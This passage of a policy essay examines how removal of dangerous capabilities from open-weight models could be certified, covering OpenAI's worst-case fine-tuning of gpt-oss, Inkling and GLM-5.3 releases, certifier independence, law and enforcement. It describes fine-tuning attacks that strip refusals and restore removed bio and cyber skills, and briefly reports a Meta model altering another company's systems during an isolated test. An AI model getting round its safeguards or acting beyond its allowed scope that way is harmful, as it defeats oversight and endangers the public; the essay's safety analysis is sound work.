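For small models, this upper limit is low. By the same arithmetic as before, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would cost about $57,500 in computing. A certifier could not truthfully promise that recovering a capability in such a model would take $1 million of computing, however thorough the removal. The limit is much higher for leading models, which Bengio and colleagues say cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it falls as training becomes more efficient.

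Existing methods fall far short of the limit, because an attacker can keep everything else the model has learned and add only the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model relearned medicine from about 0.01 percent as much text as its original training used. Nobody has tested whether that proportion would hold for a leading model. If it did, restoring the subject in a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 in computing, which is within the hypothetical team's $50,000 budget.

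## Can weights be released safely with nothing removed?

A well-funded team could probably restore any capability that current methods remove. Some developers therefore leave the capability in and assess, before release, whether a version trained to be as harmful as possible would be much worse than what people can already use. If not, the release adds little risk, and there is no removal for an attacker to undo. The firearms equivalent would be selling a working gun because nearby shops already sell equally good ones.

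OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a lighter version for its Inkling models in 2026. It is a reasonable way to clear a model for release if the model trails its rivals, but it is of little use for a model that is ahead of them.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, a strong training system and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This is a far harsher test than most removal methods have faced. For example, the attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted used about $35 of computing.

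The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

They judged the results against two standards. The fixed one was the "High" level in OpenAI's own risk framework, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For comparison they used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. The relative standard was three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

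The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On most tests, though, a rival open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

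After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. The results are reassuring about gpt-oss, but they also suggest that a better all-round agent would be better at hacking even if nobody trained it to hack.

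According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This is weak evidence about stricter filters, because a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset.

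Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try putting the filtered documents back, which may have made it look safer. gpt-oss may also have been close to the High threshold, because OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month earlier.

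### Inkling

Thinking Machines' July 2026 post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful skills easier to use.

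The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, a wide range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber skills, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Depending on what they tested, they found either no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

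Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, since it did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard. These versions remained comparable to existing open models on weapons and cyber tasks, but the post gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the results were. The attack was probably milder than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, while Wallace and colleagues also tried to make theirs more skilled.

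### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it was better at hacking than other open models. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's cyber capability as emergent and says it "developed faster than we expected" as training expanded. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if the practice worked better than planned, but "emergent" would then be misleading.

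Z.AI's figures show that its model was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8 percent for the best closed model listed. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved 39, the next-best open model solved 70, and the best closed model solved 293.

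According to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more users gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights once it had finished its evaluations. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training, which is the only one of the three that a downloader gets.

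Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement affects a few very large companies but not an attacker with a private copy.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said Z.AI was the first Chinese developer, to his knowledge, to publicly justify delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner on the framework, so his view is not independent, but the delay does seem to be a real change in practice. What the evaluation found is less clear, because the model card gives no safety results. Z.AI's account also does not explain what finding would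 have stopped the release.

### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safety measures.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned to cause harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or the developer's servers |
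| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber threats | Suspend release and evaluate again |

The green condition is demanding because it covers what a downloader could turn the model into. But the boundaries are a matter of judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the setting, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and society's defences together, instead of setting a separate test for each.

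The yellow zone fits open weights poorly, as the framework acknowledges, because most of the measures that make the risk tolerable stop working once the weights are published. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of staged release but does not assign it a zone. If the model was yellow on 14 August, something must have made it green by 28 August. Partners might have fixed enough vulnerable software, or the evaluation might have shown that the risk was lower than Z.AI feared, but the framework does not describe either.

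### Why compare with what already exists?

According to the marginal-risk argument, a developer should judge a release by how much risk it adds to what existing tools already pose. Someone who wants help with an attack will use the best tool available, so publishing a new model gives them nothing if it is no better, cheaper or easier to use than that tool. Withholding the model would still hurt the researchers and businesses that would have used it.

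The reasoning is sound only if it uses the right comparison. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss partly with closed models, because attackers can sometimes trick those into helping. But a closed model's provider can detect such a user and ban the account. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that nobody can do this to a hacker running GLM-5.2 on a private machine. An open model can therefore add risk even if it has the same score as a closed one.

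Price matters as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, looked at cyber tasks that two models both solved every time. Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost $0.28. Their scores on these tasks are equal, but an attacker could make more than 40 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money.

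### A baseline that keeps rising

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a rule lets developers publish any model that scores at most δ points above the best open one, then after *n* releases the best open model can score

$$c_n = c_0 + n\delta$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skill, that 70 is the danger level, and that the rule lets each release score up to 4 points above the best open model before it. The fifth release can then reach 70 without any developer breaking the rule. A smaller allowance would be hard to enforce because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points.

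In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target" and on the company's own framework, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline. Under a purely relative rule, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone, much as Slovakia's rules on blank-firing guns did for the rest of Europe.

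Wallace and colleagues accept part of this criticism, sharing the worry that small gains add up and recommending that developers consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI assessed both absolute and relative risk for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' post focuses on relative risk, so its finding that Inkling was no worse than other open models doesn't show whether those models were already too dangerous. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold.

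A fixed ceiling answers the objection about accumulation, but marginal risk then plays a smaller part in the decision. For a model that leads the field, the added risk is whatever the new capability makes possible. By Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 solved almost twice as many exploitation tasks as the next-best open model, which is hard to call a small addition. The developer of such a model needs to know whether it is below the ceiling. If it isn't, the developer can withhold the weights or try to remove the capability, in which case the removal would have to be certified.

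### What defenders and researchers gain

Defenders of open release reply that open models also add protection, which should be weighed against the danger they add. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a cyberattack. Z.AI argues that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed developers. It has offered to audit open-source projects and give defenders access to its models.

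Some of these benefits do not require publishing weights, though. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, whose weights were not yet available outside the company. Publishing weights also helps attackers immediately, while defenders need time to repair each system. Thinking Machines considers the net effect on security uncertain.

The benefit to research is easier to establish. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusal training comes from work on open weights, including most of the tampering experiments a certifier would rely on. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A developer could give vetted researchers private access instead, but it would then decide who could scrutinize its model.

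Another reply is that restricting open models would only move the risk elsewhere. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to open models will turn to unmonitored channels unless they have a supervised alternative. The evidence is indirect, mostly smuggled AI chips and employees using chatbots their companies had banned. Gomes expects more activity to stay where someone can audit it if governments pair restrictions with affordable, monitored access. Thinking Machines already sells a similar service that lets customers fine-tune models hosted on its servers. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw access, while customers keep much of the freedom to adapt the model.

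Hedlin opposes an American ban on open weights because Chinese models would replace American ones. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one for releasing models with nothing removed, because Hedlin also wants the United States to develop better ways of removing dangerous capabilities and to pay developers whose open models meet safety criteria.

### How close are open models now?

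In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Open models have since moved much closer to the frontier, at least in cybersecurity.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests, and its networks had no active defenders. The lag had been six to ten months for open models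 released between January and September 2025.

A few months can still be a large difference. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If open models trail by *L* months and the doubling time is *d*, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

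$$2^{L/d}$$

A lag of four to seven months then gives a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. Newer closed models have exceeded that trend, so the true factor may be higher.

Later tests of individual models gave mixed results. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks, and that its safeguards blocked none of those tasks. GLM-5.3 then did considerably better than Kimi K3 on Z.AI's exploitation tests. Neither result includes a new estimate of the lag in months. AISI had also cautioned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that closed ones made in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities.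 With the same lag, an open equivalent would have been due between August and November. GLM-5.3 was released in that period and seems to have caught up in finding flaws but not in exploiting them.

Proud and Fram wrote in November 2026 that open models had not yet reached the level at which removing dangerous capabilities from the weights becomes critical, though they expect models to reach it. They do not define that level or cite a measurement. Their statement is defensible for cybersecurity, given the remaining gap in exploitation, but Z.AI was worried enough about its own model to delay it.

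Biology is harder to judge because AISI's figures cover only cyber skills. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months in general capability. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If the same lag applied to biology, open models would have reached that level between January and July 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, and biology may not follow the general trend. A developer could check it by repeating OpenAI's biology attack on the strongest current open models and comparing the results with the fixed threshold.

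## Who should certify, and who could enforce the result?

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.AI each decided for themselves that their models were safe to publish. Outsiders tested some of those models, but the companies didn't need their approval to release them. The best testers can't stop a release, and the regulator with the most legal power doesn't issue certificates. Enforcement is even harder, because after somebody restores a dangerous capability and shares the result, hosting sites and governments can slow its spread but can't undo it.

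### What a certifier is responsible for

A British proof house certifies guns that other people have altered. European law lets one organisation both alter and certify a gun if different people do each job. That works reasonably well for guns because another examiner can repeat the measurements. Independence matters more for models because the result of a tamper test depends on how hard the testers try. A certifier that wanted to please a developer could attack the model half-heartedly and still truthfully report that every attack failed.

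A certificate also has to be credible in other countries. EU countries mostly have to accept one another's deactivation certificates. A published model is available everywhere at once, so a government that rejected its certificate couldn't keep the model out. A developer could also look for the most lenient certifier, much as the Marseille trafficker bought his guns in Spain.

Gun law leaves most of the responsibility with owners and sellers. Section 8 of Britain's 1988 Act sets no penalty for a proof house that passes a gun which still fires, and the offence Parliament added in 2017 applies to anyone who sells or gives away a badly deactivated gun. A certifier of models could reasonably accept more responsibility, but only if the certificate specifies an attack budget. If it states that recovery would cost at least $50,000 and a week later someone manages it for $200, the certifier was wrong,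 and a court could ask whether the testing was careless. The certificate would be accurate if recovery took $5 million, even if the result were a disaster. No private tester could pay for such a disaster, so liability would mainly discourage careless work.

From the start, the rules also need to include a power to withdraw certificates and require hosting sites to stop offering any model that has lost its certificate. Britain's scheme left older certificates valid after the specification changed.

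### The candidates

A certifier needs the weights before publication and a safe way to handle hazardous material, including the test questions and the models altered in tamper tests. If tampering restores a dangerous capability, the testers have made the kind of model the certificate was supposed to rule out. If that model leaked, an attacker could use it without repeating their work.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Access to weights before release | Ability to handle hazardous material | Funding |
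|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls its own release | Complete | Good in the largest companies, doubtful in small ones | Its own revenue |
| Private testers | Whatever a contract gives them | If the developer agrees | Varies; a few specialise in biology or hacking | Developers' fees and grants |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No power to compel or license | If the developer agrees | Can work with security agencies | Federal budget |
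| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No power to compel | If the developer agrees | Strong | British government |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access, fine developers and restrict models | By legal demand | Would probably rely on outside experts | EU budget |
| Chinese standards bodies | Write standards that regulators may enforce | None publicly known | Unclear | Chinese state |

Developers have everything a certifier needs except independence. Private testers can be independent, but only under the right terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, sets out such terms. It followed calls from several AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside them. The letter states that no leading AI company may own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business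 with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator must keep full editorial control. The letter also calls on companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

These conditions still allow the developer to pay for the test. A tester who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Developers could weaken that incentive by paying instead into a common fund that assigns the testers.

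CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and works with developers by agreement. It can test a published model without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's, but that is too late for a certificate that must be issued before the weights are released. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from October 2026, cites the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that Chinese models are far easier to manipulate than American ones. Foreign governments might hesitate to rely on a body whose parent department promotes American industry, particularly when that body is judging a Chinese competitor.

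The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the strongest tester on the list. It already recommends testing the worst an attacker could do by fine-tuning an open-weight model. But it has a less obvious conflict of interest. It helped create the filtered Deep Ignorance models, so if a developer used the same method, AISI would be certifying an approach it had promoted. It could assign the certification to staff who had no part in the research, as European gun law requires when the same organisation deactivates firearms and checks the result.

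China deserves more attention than most discussions of certification give it, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called for stronger safety measures in open-source AI. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. None of these measures involves testing whether a capability has been removed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on matters such as content control and intellectual property.

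### What the law requires now

AI laws in the EU, California and New York mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they have done. None of them requires a developer to remove a dangerous capability from an open-weight model or to obtain a certificate before publishing it.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It excuses developers from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, including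 with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are open. Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these binding duties.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act covers Chinese and American developers if they place a model on the EU market. This makes the AI Office the only candidate with real power over an unwilling developer. But the Act does not require approval before release, and nobody could carry out an order to recall published weights.

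California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe any part outside evaluators played, though the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach.

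The computing thresholds leave gaps. At six operations per parameter for each token, an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would require

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

This is just above the European threshold and far below California's. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models with about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. A small model built for a dangerous specialty could therefore escape the strictest duties under both laws.

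People who restore a capability will also usually escape the AI Act's duties for developers. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The $35 attack on the filtered models used less than 0.1%, even though restoring a weapons skill sounds like a significant change.

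### The American review and its exemption

On 4 August 2026 White House officials showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework follows an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review period. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the government can get access to a model in the 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance.

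The framework excludes open models by definition. People briefed at the White House told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The text was still unpublished in September, so the evidence for the exclusion comes from such accounts, which agree with one another.

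The exemption may also have been temporary. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell reported the next day in *SCOOP* (2026). A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the level of the leading closed models. No public confirmation appears to have followed by early December.

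Supporters of open models had lobbied hard that summer against restricting them. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It opposes prohibition, mainly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. That is a serious argument against a ban but not against testing, which would help defenders by showing what a new model can do.

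*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* makes a more direct case for the exemption. Oktenli argues that a model in a repository has only potential capabilities, while an agent connected to passwords, browsers and live networks can act on them. Heồncludes that the government should test working agents, especially those that a developer controls and plans to offer widely. This argument makes some sense for accidents caused by agents, but it is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads the model can connect it to those tools without government testers seeing.

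A voluntary scheme cannot do much about foreign developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese families of open models. Testing closed models may give some warning of what open ones will be able to do later. For that reason, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, earlier advised the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. But such audits would predict how capable open models will be in general, not what an attacker could restore in a particular one.

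MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the fullest case against the exemption. He argues that publishing the weights is a business decision and does not make a model less risky. His example is Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test that was meant to be isolated. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test that version less.

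MacCarthy also answers the objection that tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that safeguards on closed models can fail too, for instance when someone fine-tunes the model. This reply is not very strong, since the company hosting a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off the customer. A better reply is that the objection applies only to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A tamper test removes the safeguards and then measures which dangerous capabilities remain, so it is more useful for open models than for closed ones.

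An exemption for open models could also encourage developers to publish weights to avoid review, just as light rules on blank-firing guns drew manufacturers to that category. There isn't much sign of this yet. A voluntary review is a fairly small burden, although MacCarthy thinks this one is voluntary in name only because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

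If the White House did include open models, its secrecy would make a pass less useful. A certifier has good reasons to keep test questions private. But if the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished, a hosting site in France cannot tell which claim the testers checked or what kind of attacker they assumed.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes to make independent risk evaluation a condition of an antitrust safe harbour that the leading American developers have requested from Congress. The safe harbour would let them cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models, without being sued for collusion. A developer that claimed it would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed the evaluation. The proposal's main purpose is to give developers an American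 alternative to Chinese models, which now dominate open-weight AI.

The protection could also help safety. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but tested only models they had already released, possibly because they feared regulators' attention. Sharing unreleased models and unpublished safety research would raise more antitrust concerns. Developers with a clear exemption could attack one another's models before release, which would add skilled testers at little public cost. They would still be competitors, though, and might test each other leniently if they all expected the same in return.

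The proposal would give evaluators more influence than they have now, since a developer would need their approval to meet its side of the bargain, but it would also put them under pressure. If a company has publicly promised a model by June, an evaluator who finds a problem in May threatens both the schedule and the company's legal protection. Evaluators could be strict if a developer kept the safe harbour when a model failed, because failing would then do the developer little harm. Otherwise, developers would push hard for a pass.

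More scheduled releases would also give evaluators more chances to make an irreversible mistake. The risk is smaller if developers publish older models that rivals have already matched. And the proposal does nothing about Chinese developers, who don't need American antitrust protection.

### The Paris declaration

Governments outside the United States have been moving towards external testing, at least on paper. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The Paris Call, as the text that leaders and companies signed in Paris on 9 November is often known, is more cautious.

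In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". With these qualifiers, a company could honour the commitment without changing anything it does. In an earlier, stronger passage, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with credible third-party evaluation. But no authority has yet set a standard for capability removal that they could comply with.

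In the declaration, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. They do not commit to any particular measure. They also promise ways to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

Nine governments, including those of Britain, France, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Call, as did nine companies. The companies include OpenAI and Mistral AI, which both publish weights, and Hugging Face, whose support is useful because it hosts so many open models. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google, Meta, or the governments of the United States and China. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. That criticism is fair,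 but the plan for shared technical standards and comparable test results would help a future certifier, because without comparable tests one country has no basis for trusting another's certificate.

### After a certified model is restored

Suppose a model passes certification, the developer publishes it, and two months later someone restores the missing capability and uploads the result. Versions of open models with their safeguards removed already circulate widely. The usual view is that nothing can be done at that point. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would only stop legitimate users.

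Peng is right about the speed. If a restored model were as popular as gpt-oss-120b, people would download it about 70 times a minute, so a hosting site that took a day to remove it would have allowed about 100,000 downloads. Most restored models would attract far less interest, and many downloads are repeats by the same users or automated systems. Still, a few determined people will have copies before any authority has examined the model.

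MacCarthy replies that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares this with gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is good for casual users, since driving a model underground makes it harder to find and less attractive to ordinary companies. But MacCarthy overstates the need for a platform, because anyone who has a copy can send it directly to others.

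Hosting sites nevertheless have the most immediate power to act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, even though it can't reverse a release. The host has to recognise the model first, since a user may upload it again under another name or after more fine-tuning. Researchers are working on watermarks in the weights and on ways to infer which model another was derived from. Both can fail when someone tries to hide a model's origin. AISI compares them to fingerprints in criminal investigations and expects the main obstacle to be building them into the platforms. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, so the withdrawal of a certificate would have to apply to the model's descendants too.

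Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, which few people can run on their own hardware. A provider could refuse to offer a model with a withdrawn certificate in its own catalogue, but it would find it harder to stop a customer who rents processors and loads the model privately. Providers could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, but finding a forbidden model among their files would mean inspecting private work, which banks and hospitals would reasonably resist. Customers could also still use servers outside the jurisdiction. MacCarthy accepts this and sees cooperation with China as the remedy.

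Export controls can be very effective before a model's weights are published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers worldwide. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, a directive could have stopped the company from uploading them again but not stopped people abroad from using existing copies. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work for open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

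None of these measures can begin until somebody learns that the capability is back, and the developer of an open model cannot see how people use it. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as misuse of a similar model on the developer's own servers, and checking modified versions on public sites. Current laws often would not require anyone to report the event. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts tampering with weights only if the tampering was unauthorised and caused death or injury. If a hobbyist restored a biology capability under a licence that permits modification, and nobody was harmed, the developer would probably not have to report it. The Paris declaration is broader. Its signatories want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm", but it does not oblige them to do so.

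Announcing that someone has restored a model's dangerous capability is itself risky, because readers learn that a finished copy exists and roughly what to search for. When police warn that a type of pistol is easy to convert, as British police did with blank-firing pistols in 2025, a reader still has to find one and do the work. A certifier should probably tell hosting sites and cloud providers in confidence first, then publish the certificate's withdrawal once they have had time to act. Security researchers handle software flaws in a similar way, although they can usually expect a fix to follow.

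If certificates have an expiry date, no one has to prove that a particular model has failed. When a one-year certificate expires, for example, hosts can stop offering the model unless it has passed a new test with current attacks. Companies that need certified software would then switch to something else. AISI also suggests that developers replace a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the harmful one becomes obsolete sooner. That should work for people who want a good general model, but it won't work for someone who wants the old one for its harmful capabilities.

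### False assurance and the cost of having no certificate

A wrong certificate can do more harm than no certificate, because people relax. A host might skip its own checks, a ministry might delay spending on other defences, and a developer might publish a model it would otherwise have kept back. How much this matters depends on what would happen without certificates. Suppose developers would publish a share *q* of the models that are truly dangerous. Under a rule that allows only certified releases, suppose the certifier wrongly passes a share *s*, and that each wrongly certified model does *k* times as much harm as an uncertified one. The rule reduces harm if

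$$s \times k < q$$

As an invented example, let *q* be 0.5 and *k* be 1.5. If a certifier wrongly passes 20 percent of dangerous models, the left side is 0.3 and the rule helps. If the certifier wrongly passes 40 percent, the left side is 0.6 and the public would be better off with no certificates. The formula leaves out the benefits lost when harmless models are blocked, which would be considerable if the test also wrongly failed many of them.

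Nobody has measured *s* for capability removal, but it could be high for ambitious claims. Two published defences, TAR and data filtering, looked much stronger in their first tests than in later ones. Certifiers would make fewer mistakes with a modest claim, such as that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restore the capability. They can also influence *k* through their wording. The label "safe for open release" encourages people to drop other precautions. A statement that the model withstood a named set of attacks costing up to $50,000 gives a host or a ministry much less reason to do so.

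Having no certificate also causes problems. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release, and that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework. A developer that spends heavily on removal therefore has trouble proving that its model is safer than a competitor's, and has less reason to spend the money next time. A modest certificate would help with this even if it didn't stop determined attackers. For capabilities that could contribute to mass deaths, wrongly certifying a model is much worse than wrongly refusing to, since the developer can still publish a refused model later if it turns out to be harmless.
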